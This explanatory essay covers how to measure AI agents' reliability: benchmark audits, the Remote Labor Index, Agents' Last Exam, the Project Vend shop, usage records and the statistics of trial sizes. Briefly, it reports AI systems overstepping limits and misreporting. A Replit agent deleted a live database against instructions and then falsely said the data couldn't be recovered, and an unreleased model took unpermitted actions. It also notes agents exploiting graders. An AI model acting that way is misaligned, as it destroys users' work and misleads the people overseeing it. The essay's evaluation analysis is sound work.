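Audits take a lot of work and still miss faults. Three experts had approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI found the 82 faulty ones. For OSWorld 2.0, two people completed each task, and the researchers then reviewed several leading agents' attempts. This second step is valuable because agents often find valid solutions that the person who wrote the answer key didn't think of.

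Reading the records of runs can reveal cheating and unfair failures, but only if the records are complete. Dong and colleagues couldn't tell what had happened in 5 of their 150 runs. Whoever reads the records should also check the successful runs, because exploits will be among them.

Hidden tests stop an agent from writing its answer to fit the grader. The agent must not have access to them at any point during the run, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results show, and they must also be kept out of its training data. OpenAI now favours tasks that specialists write in private and trained reviewers grade as a whole, as in GDPval, its test of professional work. However, outsiders can't easily check a private test for mistakes.

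Blind human grading of every run would take too long, but grading a sample can correct a program's score. Suppose a program passes 700 of 1,000 runs. People who can't see its verdicts grade 50 random passes and 50 random failures, and find that 10% of the passes were bad and 20% of the failures were good. The best estimate of the number of successes is 690, made up of 630 runs the program passed and 60 it failed. The program's 70% pass rate is close to the estimated success rate of 69%, even though it misgraded about 130 runs, including about 70 bad ones that it passed.

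## Long projects and agents in actual use

Programs can check simple results, such as whether a calendar entry exists, but they can't reliably tell whether a client would pay for a logo. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) therefore had people judge whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's work on whole freelance projects. This kind of test is closer to real use than a set of short tasks. Experiments in which an agent runs a business for weeks are closer still, as are records of what happens when people use agents in their own work.

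### Would a client accept the work?

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects. Most are past jobs by freelancers from the platform Upwork. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. One project is to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover. Another is to redesign a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone and deliver a 3D model and realistic images in two colours of gold. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, at a median cost of $200.

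The agent gets the brief and the files and hands in its work. Three evaluators compare that work with the professional's version, and it passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept it. There is no partial credit. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics but found that a design could meet every condition and still look unprofessional.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the work is bad. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every piece of AI work that passed, which is more reassuring.

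In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. It would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 total. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in about 46% of the work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, with some overlap. Some videos ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Agents did better at sound effects, logos and written reports.

That 2.5% figure is now out of date. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three newer models.

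| Agent | Projects passed | Number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 of 240 projects that evaluators had judged by then. Fable 5 also leads Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The index has no entry for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the best agents of late 2026 may well do better than Fable 5.

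Part of the improvement probably comes from the set-up. The original spending limit was $30 per project, according to Scale Labs. The newer agents could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer found nothing more to fix or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this loop improved the results, but it doesn't say by how much.

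If every attempt by Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget, each accepted project would have cost about $950, including failed attempts, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals' work. The actual cost was lower because many attempts stayed below the limit, but a client would still have had to review five unusable projects for every usable one.

### An automatic judge that was too generous

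Having paid evaluators judge every project is slow, so the Center for AI Safety tried to build an automatic judge. The center gave an agent both versions of the work, had it open them in real applications, and adjusted the agent's strictness until it passed about 3% of older models' projects, as the human evaluators had.

The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. For GPT-5.5, the judge passed about 43 projects and people passed 15, so people failed at least 28 of the projects the judge passed.

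GPT-5.5, for example, failed a project that asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. It delivered an attractive image made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model to discover this, and agents are still bad at operating 3D software. A busy client might also miss the problem until the builder needed the measurements.

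The automatic judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help researchers choose between two versions of an agent, but they can't use it to measure how much of the work is good enough to use.

### Length isn't always the difficulty

On METR's mostly technical tasks, agents succeed less often as the tasks take people longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long the professional had worked on them, it found that the success rate stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents could finish some digital art or code in minutes where a person would need hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

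With only 15 to 38 successes per model, the exact shape of the trend is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to use a time horizon measured on coding tasks to predict how well an agent will do other work. In a household, an agent may have more trouble with a ten-minute errand than with a ten-hour report.

The Remote Labor Index is an incomplete guide to errands in other ways. The professional who did each job also supplied the brief, so the researchers could make sure it contained everything needed. They excluded projects that required talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see the results. An agent that passed all 240 projects might still book the wrong flights for the parent who wanted to go to Lisbon "around half-term", because the index doesn't test whether it would ask which dates suit.

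Other features of the test put agents at a disadvantage. A freelancer would usually revise the work after a client asked for changes, but these agents got no feedback on their first drafts. They were also compared with experienced professionals, who averaged 2,341 hours on Upwork, using work those professionals had finished and chosen to provide. An ordinary freelancer given the same 240 briefs would surely fail some of them. The study didn't measure how many, so we don't know how far 15.8% is from a typical person's score.

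### The experts' own projects

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a test led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, covers a wider range of work and grades it automatically. More than 250 professionals in 55 fields, including finance, law, manufacturing and education, submitted projects they had already completed, which had taken them days or weeks. Engineers turned each project into a task on a virtual computer with the software a specialist would use, and a group of experts then checked the reference answer and the scoring.

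The most common kind of grader works in two stages. Suppose an agent has to write the instructions for a machine that cuts a metal part. The grader first checks whether the cutting tool would crash into anything. If it would, the score is zero. Otherwise, the grader measures how closely the finished part would match the design. The agent passes only with full marks.

The harsh first stage makes sense for work like this, where one collision can ruin the part and the machine. It would also suit flight booking, where a grader could give zero for a wrong passenger name and judge the fare only if the name was right.

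The best combination of model and harness in the paper, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 24.0% of the tasks. The researchers sorted the tasks into three groups, which overlap slightly.

| Group | Tasks | Passed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term: leading agents can do part of the work | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum: at least one task from every field | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam: the hardest work | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

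The first and last groups are poor guides to how well agents do professional work in general, because the researchers describe both by how well current agents handle them. If a task counts as hard partly because most agents fail it, we should expect low scores on the hard tasks. The middle group is more informative because it covers every field, whether or not agents are good at it.

Early press reports gave slightly different numbers. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported a best result of 26.2% overall and 8.6% on the hardest group, using figures from a version of the paper that the researchers later revised. It also said that the researchers had gathered 1,490 assignments and described the 26.2% as a share of all the assignments, but the published results cover only the public ones, about a tenth of the collection. The researchers keep most of the rest private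 so that developers can't train on them.

Agents have improved since then. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, a page from one of the project's funders, shows Claude Opus 5.5 passing 38.2% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra 34.2% and GPT-6 Sol 32.2%. The rise from 24% to 38% is probably a fair comparison, though the harness changed as well as the model. The size of the test has varied, with 147 public tasks listed on that page and 122 in a version Snorkel AI describes elsewhere, but all three percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 152, the number in the paper, and not out of 147 or 122.

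Opus 5.5 cost an estimated $1,340 for the whole set, or about $23 for each task it passed. GPT-6 Sol cost $318, or about $6.50 for each task it passed. Both are low prices for work that took a professional days, provided that someone can tell which tasks passed and which failed. The models' average scores, 63.2% and 56.5%, suggest that many of the failures were partly correct, and partly correct work is often the hardest to check.

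### Why the professional tasks went wrong

Sun and colleagues sorted the failed runs of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, by cause. About three quarters failed because the agent misunderstood the task or chose the wrong approach. The researchers conclude that agents lack specialist knowledge more than they lack the skill to carry out a plan.

About a third of the public tasks call mainly for a program with windows and menus, such as a design package, but most agents seldom used one and wrote their own short programs instead. This can work for rearranging a spreadsheet, but specialist software often has a profession's rules built in, and an agent bypasses those rules when it doesn't use the software.

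If missing expertise is the main problem, a pass rate of 24% or 38% may understate how well agents would handle household tasks such as ordering groceries, which require no training in fields like metalwork. But errands bring difficulties that the tested tasks leave out, such as a website that blocks agents or a price that changes at checkout. Running a particular family's life also takes its own expertise, such as knowing that the grandmother can't manage stairs, which an agent can't get from general training.

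*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes a related point about the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. Brand and Burnham expect better scores to go along with more useful AI. But they argue that even a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A designer, for example, also has to find out what the client wants and notice when that changes.

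Both tests end when the agent hands in its work, so they don't show what happens when a mistake carries over to the next day, as it would in a shop.

### An agent keeps a shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying.

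Claudius had to choose the stock, find wholesalers, set prices and avoid running out of money. Willison's *Project Vend* lists some of Claudius's tools, including a way to keep notes, web search, and access to the office's messaging system for talking to customers. People from Andon Labs did the physical restocking.

The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into selling them things, especially tungsten cubes, at a large loss. Anthropic later recalled that Claudius at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), a summary by the software company IntuitionLabs, says that Claudius could handle individual jobs, such as researching suppliers and dealing with requests, but that its mistakes and discounts added up.

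Few benchmarks would have caught the loss from these discounts. Each one might have looked reasonable to a grader who saw only that conversation, but the loss came from repeated discounts to customers who had learned how to ask for them. These customers were also unusually mischievous, since they worked for an AI company and wanted to see what would happen. An ordinary shop would attract fewer such people, but some of them would try to get something more valuable than a metal cube.

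For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius a newer model and a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash that set business goals and approved strategies. The Decoder reported that the shop became profitable and that loss-making weeks largely stopped. The agents still needed watching. The manager was supposed to bring discipline, but it and Claudius also drifted into conversations about "eternal transcendence".

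The improvement can't be credited to the better model alone because, as IntuitionLabs points out, the new model, new instructions, extra tools and new roles all arrived together. To find out which of them helped, the companies would have had to change one at a time or run several similar shops side by side. People, not Claudius, chose these changes, including the addition of a manager, after seeing what had gone wrong in the first phase. A count of human interventions should include this redesign as well as the restocking.

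Profit can also hide mistakes, because gains on some sales offset losses on others. A shop that makes $1 on each of 200 drinks and loses $100 on one tungsten cube still ends the week $100 ahead, and the owner may never look into the loss. But when a parent books ten trips correctly and another in the wrong name, the ten correct bookings don't make up for the wrong one.

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the experiment had grown into shops and cafés run by AI. That growth is a sign of confidence in the agents, but measuring their reliability would require the shops' accounts, including the hours people spent fixing problems.

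### The same shop, many times over

A real shop can't be rerun from its first day, so nobody can tell whether Claudius was unlucky in its first month or lucky later. Andon Labs had already avoided this problem in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business it published in 2025. Every run starts from the same position, and the agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee.

The test measures whether an agent keeps making easy decisions sensibly over a long period of simulated time. In the original results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed. An agent might misread a delivery date or forget an order, then go off on a tangent from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns didn't clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a bigger memory probably wouldn't have prevented them.

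An average profit would have hidden those collapses. An owner with a hundred machines could perhaps accept a few failures if the rest did well, but someone with one shop would care much more about the worst run than about the average.

IntuitionLabs says that some models can now build up substantial wealth over a simulated year. This is some evidence that agents have become better at sticking to a goal. But the simulation's designers decide how its customers and suppliers behave, and they can't easily foresee unusual demand from real customers, such as an office full of people who want tungsten cubes.

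### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Some long projects much larger than these shops have succeeded. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, and has described how AI agents ported it. Porting a program means rebuilding it on a new foundation, such as a different programming language, without changing what it does. By his account, the port covered 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

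That is almost 49,000 lines a day. To read them all in an eight-hour day, the engineer would have had to read 100 lines a minute without a break. The engineer must therefore have trusted the result mostly for reasons other than having read it.

Bun had a full test suite, a large collection of small programs that each check one thing Bun should do. An agent could run the tests after each change and keep trying until they passed. The old version of Bun also showed what the new one should do, so an agent could check how the old code behaved whenever the instructions were unclear.

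The port is strong evidence that agents can do an enormous amount of work when they have such a test suite. An agent booking a family holiday has no earlier, correct version of the holiday to compare with, and no program that reports an error when the hotel is too far from the beach. It also can't book the flights forty times and keep the version that works. Anyone who wrote a complete set of tests for the holiday, covering every date, name, budget and preference, would already have done much of the planning.

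Even in coding, a change can pass its tests and still not be good enough to accept. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed. A thorough test suite should catch more problems than the ones in that study did, but it can't show whether people will find the new code easy to work on in two years.

The port is also a single success that its creator chose to write about. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it was buying Bun, so the account doesn't come from a neutral customer. The public mostly sees the ambitious AI projects that went well, and other teams may have tried something similar and given up without telling anyone.

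### What records of use can show

The obvious remedy is to look at everything people do with agents, including the dull parts, but usually only the companies that run the agents have those records. In February 2026, Anthropic published some of its own, mostly about Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*.

Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it stopped, but its longest stretches were getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

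These figures count the minutes the agent spent, so they aren't comparable with METR's time horizons. They also don't measure the quality of the work. On ClawBench, one agent spent its full half hour on Airbnb repeating actions that made no progress, and that time would still have counted as a long stretch of independent work.

Anthropic also looked at how closely people supervised the agent. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users.

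People who trust an agent more also interrupt it more, probably because they supervise it differently. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, since they can refuse the next one, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when they see it going wrong.

Interruptions are therefore a poor measure of failure. A user might stop an agent because it is about to delete the wrong file, or because they have just remembered something they forgot to mention. A user who doesn't interrupt may be satisfied with the agent's work or may not be watching, as when Operator bought a dozen eggs.

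### People delegate what already works

A deeper problem with records of use is that people choose which tasks to give an agent. Someone who has seen an agent mismanage their calendar stops giving it that task. Such failures then stop appearing in the records, even though the agent has not improved.

Suppose a household has 100 errands in a year, 60 easy and 40 hard. Its first agent succeeds at 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The household soon learns this and delegates 50 easy errands and only two hard ones. A year later, the household gets an agent that is better at both, and delegates far more hard errands.

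| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy errands | 95% | 98% |
| Success on hard errands | 30% | 60% |
| Errands delegated | 50 easy, 2 hard | 55 easy, 35 hard |
| Success rate in the records | 92.5% | 83.2% |
| Success rate if it did all 100 | 69% | 82.8% |

In the records, the first agent looks much more reliable than it would be if the family gave it every errand. The second agent looks worse than the first, although it is better at every kind of errand. OpenAI warned of a similar problem with its own research agents, since its staff may have given them different tasks as the models improved.

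The records are still useful despite both distortions. If the family wants to know whether to keep delegating the same 52 errands, 92.5% is the right figure. It misleads only if someone applies it to errands the family has kept for itself.

The records also don't capture the corrections people make to an agent's work. If an agent orders two bags of onions instead of two onions, most people will return or keep the extra onions, and few will report the mistake. The company records a completed order and a customer who came back the next week. Similarly, an employee may rewrite half of an agent's report before sending it on, and the manager who reads it will think the agent did well.

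Suppose an agent completes 100 orders, 90 of them correctly. Users fix eight of the ten mistakes without telling the company and complain about the other two. If the company counts every order without a complaint as a success, it will report a 98% success rate and won't know how much time users spent fixing the eight mistakes.

Usage records can also make an agent look less reliable than it is. A user may close the window because they changed their mind about a purchase, and the records may count this as a failure. Another user may reject good work because they never explained what they wanted. It is probably more common for users to fix an agent's mistakes without reporting them, because they need the result, but a company would have to ask its users to find out.

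### The failures that everybody hears about

News reports have the opposite bias, because an agent that destroys something makes a much better story than one that doesn't. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which lets people make software by describing what they want. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the app's live database, including records on more than 1,200 company executives. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't get the data back.

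The false report could have done as much harm as the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and started over. A user can recover from many mistakes if the agent describes them accurately.

The story doesn't show how often Replit's agent deletes live databases. To work that out, we would need to know how many people had given it access to one, and how many had lost one without reporting it publicly. One deletion in a thousand projects would be alarming, but one in ten million would be hard to distinguish from human programmers' mistakes.

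The failure was still useful because it revealed a danger that no average would have shown. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company moved to separate its agent's development databases from live ones. This fix doesn't require a more careful agent, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if it badly misreads its instructions.

Developers catch some failures before release. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In the company's internal tests, the model sometimes did things it had no permission to do. OpenAI's highest-scoring model in the ShellBench results that November was still the older GPT-6 Astra.

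The decision is evidence that a company can find such a problem before its customers do. It also means that records of use will contain nothing about how GPT-6.1 Astra behaves in people's homes and offices, because they will cover only the agents that their makers thought fit to sell. Customers need to know about those agents, but records limited to them can make the newest models in general seem better behaved than they are. The phrase "not reliably" is also vague, since it fits a model that oversteps its permissions in one run out of ten as well as one that does so in one run out of ten thousand.

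## How many trials a claim of reliability needs

A tester needs far more runs to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand than a rate of one in ten. Operator entered a shopping list correctly in all ten of OpenAI's attempts, but an agent that fails one run in ten on average would also succeed in all ten 35% of the time.

### What a clean record proves

If an agent succeeds with probability R on each run, and the runs are independent, it gets through n runs without a failure with probability R^n. To support a claim that the agent is at least 99% reliable, a tester can choose n so that an agent with exactly 99% reliability would have no more than a 5% chance of a clean record. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report on self-driving cars from the research organisation RAND, give the general formula:

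n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

where C is the confidence level, here 95%. For R = 0.99 the answer is 299 runs, and for R = 0.999 it is 2,995.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. (The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.) The rule is slightly too cautious for small tests. For Operator's ten runs without a failure, it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact figure is 26%. For a Thinkingbox task that an agent passed in all 20 runs, the exact bound is 14%, so the agent could still fail it about one time in seven.

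The 95% describes the test rather than the agent. Among agents that are exactly 99% reliable, about one in twenty would pass the 299-run test by luck.

A single failure makes the requirement much harder to meet. These are the numbers of runs that support each claim with 95% confidence:

| Claimed reliability | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
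| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The tester has to decide before starting how many failures to allow. Someone who plans 299 runs, sees one failure and then carries on to 473 gives the agent two chances to pass. An agent that is exactly 99% reliable would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Even if each test keeps the 5% rate, a developer who tests five such agents and publishes only the best result has a 23% chance of seeing at least one pass.

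The numbers in the table are also minimums, and a good agent may well fail such a small test. An agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time fails half as often as a 99% claim allows, but it would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. To give it about an 80% chance of passing, the tester would need roughly 1,940 runs, more than six times the minimum, and would have to allow up to 12 failures.

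### Why repeating a task is no substitute for more tasks

These numbers hold only if each run is a separate random draw from the errands the claim covers. If an agent books the same London to Lisbon flight 299 times without a mistake, we learn a lot about that booking but little about bookings in general.

Suppose an agent always succeeds on 95% of errands and always fails on the other 5%. If a tester picks 15 errands at random and runs each 20 times, there is a 46% chance that none of them is an errand the agent fails, in which case all 300 runs will succeed. If the tester instead picks 300 different errands at random and runs each once, the chance that all 300 runs will succeed is about one in five million.

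The same problem affects ordinary benchmark scores. If researchers run T tasks K times each, the variance of the average score is

(B + W/K) / T,

where B measures how much the agent's success rate varies from task to task, and W how much its results vary between runs of the same task. Taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score on all the tasks the researchers could have drawn. More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

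GPT-6 Astra's 62.5% on ShellBench comes from 4,500 runs on only 100 tasks. In the worst case, where success depends entirely on the task, the choice of tasks alone would leave a standard error of 4.8 points (the square root of 0.625 × 0.375 / 100). We can estimate from the share of tasks on which Astra had mixed results in three attempts that its standard error would be 4.8 points with one run per task, 4.2 with three and 3.8 with an unlimited number. If all 4,500 runs had been on different tasks, the standard error would have been 0.7 points.

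A benchmark can therefore look more precise than it is. Koc and colleagues report that a typical combination of model and harness had a standard deviation of only two points between its three rounds of attempts. That is a fair measure of how much the score would change if they ran the same 100 tasks again, but not if they used 100 different tasks.

Repeated runs are still needed to estimate pass^k, but a tester limited to 1,000 runs will usually learn more about overall reliability from 500 tasks run twice than from 50 tasks run 20 times. If a benchmark's tasks differ from the errands people actually have, adding more tasks like them won't correct the resulting bias, which the standard error doesn't include.

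### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Finding out which of two agents is better takes fewer tasks than finding out how good either one is, provided both attempt the same tasks. If the sample includes many hard tasks, both scores fall, but the difference between them may hardly change.

Here is an invented result for two agents that attempt the same 100 tasks once each:

| | Second agent passes | Second agent fails |
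|---|---|---|
| **First agent passes** | 50 | 13 |
| **First agent fails** | 3 | 34 |

The first agent scores 63% and the second 53%. If they had attempted two separate sets of 100 tasks, the standard error of the ten-point difference would be 6.9 points and the 95% interval would run from about −4 to 24, so the second agent might be the better one. Because they attempted the same tasks, the results can be paired, and only the 16 tasks on which the agents differ affect the comparison. The standard error falls to 3.9 points and the interval runs from about 2 to 18.

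Koc and colleagues used pairing to compare how often agents broke a safety condition. They repeatedly drew random sets from their 100 tasks, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference each time. The share of runs that broke a condition was 11.1 percentage points higher for Gemini 4 Carbon than for Astra, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 16.1. The gap between the best and worst harnesses was only 3.0 points, but its interval of 1.9 to 4.1 still excludes zero.

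Pairing helps most when the two agents tend to fail the same tasks. It doesn't make either agent's own score more certain, so it can support a claim that one agent is better than the other, but not a claim that an agent is 99% reliable.

### Software that nobody could test for long enough

Safety engineers faced this problem decades ago, with much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a life-critical system, such as an aircraft's controls, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Even with ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

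They also could not solve the problem by fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement. For one experimental program, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by estimating future reliability from a period without failures. If the failure rate is constant and we start with no opinion about what it is, then a system that has run for t hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another t hours without one. By the same reasoning, an agent that has handled 50 errands correctly for a family has about an even chance of handling all of the next 50 correctly.

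Reliability can improve slowly with testing. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The engineers had found the bugs that caused frequent failures first, so each later fix removed a rarer problem.

Kalra and Paddock applied the arithmetic to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. To show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, developers would need about 11 billion miles, which would take the same 100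 cars roughly 500 years.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like those in *Driving to Safety* use a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a different method. This objection applies to the larger figure but not to the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula for a clean record.

Adding a second agent to catch the first one's errors doesn't remove the need for testing, because the tester has to test the two as a pair. Suppose a booking agent gets one booking in 100 wrong, and a second agent misses one error in 100. Only one wrong booking in 10,000 should get through, provided the second agent is no more likely to miss the first agent's mistakes than any others. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the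 same inputs far more often than independent programs would have.

### Where errands differ from aircraft

Most errands can be held to a much lower standard than aviation. Supporting a claim of 99% reliability takes hundreds or thousands of runs, which agents can do quickly. A median ShellBench run took no more than three minutes. At three minutes each, 2,995 runs would take about 150 hours of computer time, or an hour and a half with 100 copies running in parallel. Koc and colleagues completed 53,100 runs in two weeks. At Astra's average of $1.10 per run, 2,995 runs would cost about $3,300.

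Butler and Finelli allowed for this exception. They calculated that, if each test took a tenth of a second, a system receiving ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, but one receiving a single input a day would need only 1.3 years. A household that delegates one errand a day is closer to the second case. They also warned that somebody has to decide whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than running the program. This is the main difficulty with errands, because their failures can be much harder to notice than a car crash. A booking in the name "Kate" may look correct until the family reaches the airport.

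Many steps are also reversible, and an agent that gets 1% of them wrong may be acceptable. The older lesson applies fully to rare failures that can't be undone, especially when an agent has many users. Koc and colleagues cite Meta's report that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada set up its Muse agent within six weeks. If each of them delegated one errand a week, a serious failure in one of every 100,000 errands would mean about 100 serious failures a week. To rule out a rate that high, a tester would need to run about 300,000 different errands without a serious failure.

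Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to prove such extreme reliability. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they added separate safety mechanisms. The payment check in the Travelport flight purchase works on the same principle. If the payment system rejects every charge the user hasn't approved, the agent doesn't need a one-in-a-million rate of wrong payments. The tester can examine this check separately, and it is far simpler than the agent.

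### How evidence goes out of date

A test result applies only to the model and harness tested, and to the websites as they were that week. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the reliability of ordinary software also depends on where it is used, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. On ShellBench, Astra's pass rate differed by almost ten points between two harnesses. Even if the agent stays the same, the task changes when an airline redesigns its checkout page.

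An update can make an agent worse even when it fixes a known fault. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that the only way to become confident it hasn't is to run the software for a long time afterwards. A new model usually changes an agent much more than a repair would.

A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next agent will be reliable. If all n previous products met the target and we know nothing else, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2) under a simple formula. After five reliable agents in a row, that is 86%. The formula treats the new agent as a typical member of the series, so it may overestimate the chance if the agent has new tools or more freedom to act.

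Results from an old version are still useful after an update. A tester can run the new version on the tasks that the old one passed and compare the results task by task. If the update breaks 1% of those tasks, running 299 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one broken task. Any published claim should name the model, the harness release, the permitted sites and the test dates, and say which changes would require a new test.

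### A trial of the flight-booking errand

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability has to be explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. "This agent can book travel" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be "When British households ask for an economy flight for up to five people, this agent, in this harness, reaches the correct outcome at least 99% of the time without human help."

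The tester would first ask several thousand households to record every flight they want over a few months, including those they wouldn't trust an agent to book. Drawing tasks at random from these records avoids testing only the errands people already delegate. The tester would take one request per household, keep the household's wording, and collect the facts the household would give if asked, such as school dates and the names on passports. The tester would keep the requests secret until the trial ended and use new ones in a later trial.

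Before the first run, the tester would publish definitions of success and harm. A booking would succeed if it had the right passengers, suitable dates and the required bags, at a total price the user had approved. If every suitable airline barred AI agents, the correct outcome would be to tell the user. The tester would report these cases separately, since an agent could otherwise score well by declining difficult bookings. Harm would include unapproved payments, duplicate tickets and disclosed passport details. Like Rabanser and colleagues, the tester would score harm separately, because an agent that booked 99.5% of trips correctly but sent one family's passport scans to a stranger shouldn't pass.

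Each request would get five runs. The first would use live sites that permit agents, a real card and a refundable fare, and only this run would count towards the 99% claim. The tester would check the ticket, cancel it and track the refund. The other four runs would use copies of the sites, because buying the same seats five times would cost too much and take them away from real travellers. Two of these runs would repeat the request exactly. For another, the household would make the request again in its own words a week later, so the test wouldn't rely on a language model to invent paraphrases. The last would include a fault that persists after a retry, such as an empty list of flights or a fare that rises at checkout.

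Ordinary adults and professional assistants would do the same tasks as a baseline, with the same request, access and chance to ask questions. Graders wouldn't know which bookings came from agents. Without this comparison, nobody can tell whether a 97% success rate is poor or is better than most families manage on their own. Kalra and Paddock warn that a human baseline is uncertain and can change. The American road death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, and people may similarly get better or worse at booking flights as travel sites change.

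The tester would also log every question, approval, correction and takeover, and how many minutes each one took. A run should count as a failure if someone had to catch a mistake, such as the agent picking the wrong month, but not if they only approved the final price as planned. The tester could then use the log to check whether delegating the task saved any time.

Some errors appear only later, so the tester would check the card statement, the airline's records and the refund after a few days and again after a month. Because the tester cancels the tickets, testing how the agent deals with a cancelled return flight would require a separate group of households that keep their tickets and travel.

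Finally, the tester shouldn't sell agents, harnesses or payment services. The developer would hand over a fixed version and have no say in which results are published. The tester would register each trial in advance so that failed ones couldn't be left out.

### How large the trial would be

At the practical sizes below, an agent that fails half as often as permitted has about an 80% chance of passing. The estimates assume that each model run costs $7.51, the average for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ClawBench, and that each fare is £300. Each request needs two live bookings, one by the agent and one by a person. Making the human booking and having two graders check both takes an hour and a half of people's time in total. The fares and times are rough guesses.

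| | 95% claim | 99% claim |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of tasks, with no failures | 59 | 299 |
| Practical number of tasks, with up to 12 failures | 390 | 1,940 |
| Agent runs, at five per task | 1,950 | 9,700 |
| Model costs | $15,000 | $73,000 |
| People's time | 585 hours | 2,910 hours |
| Fares paid, mostly refundable | £234,000 | £1.16 million |

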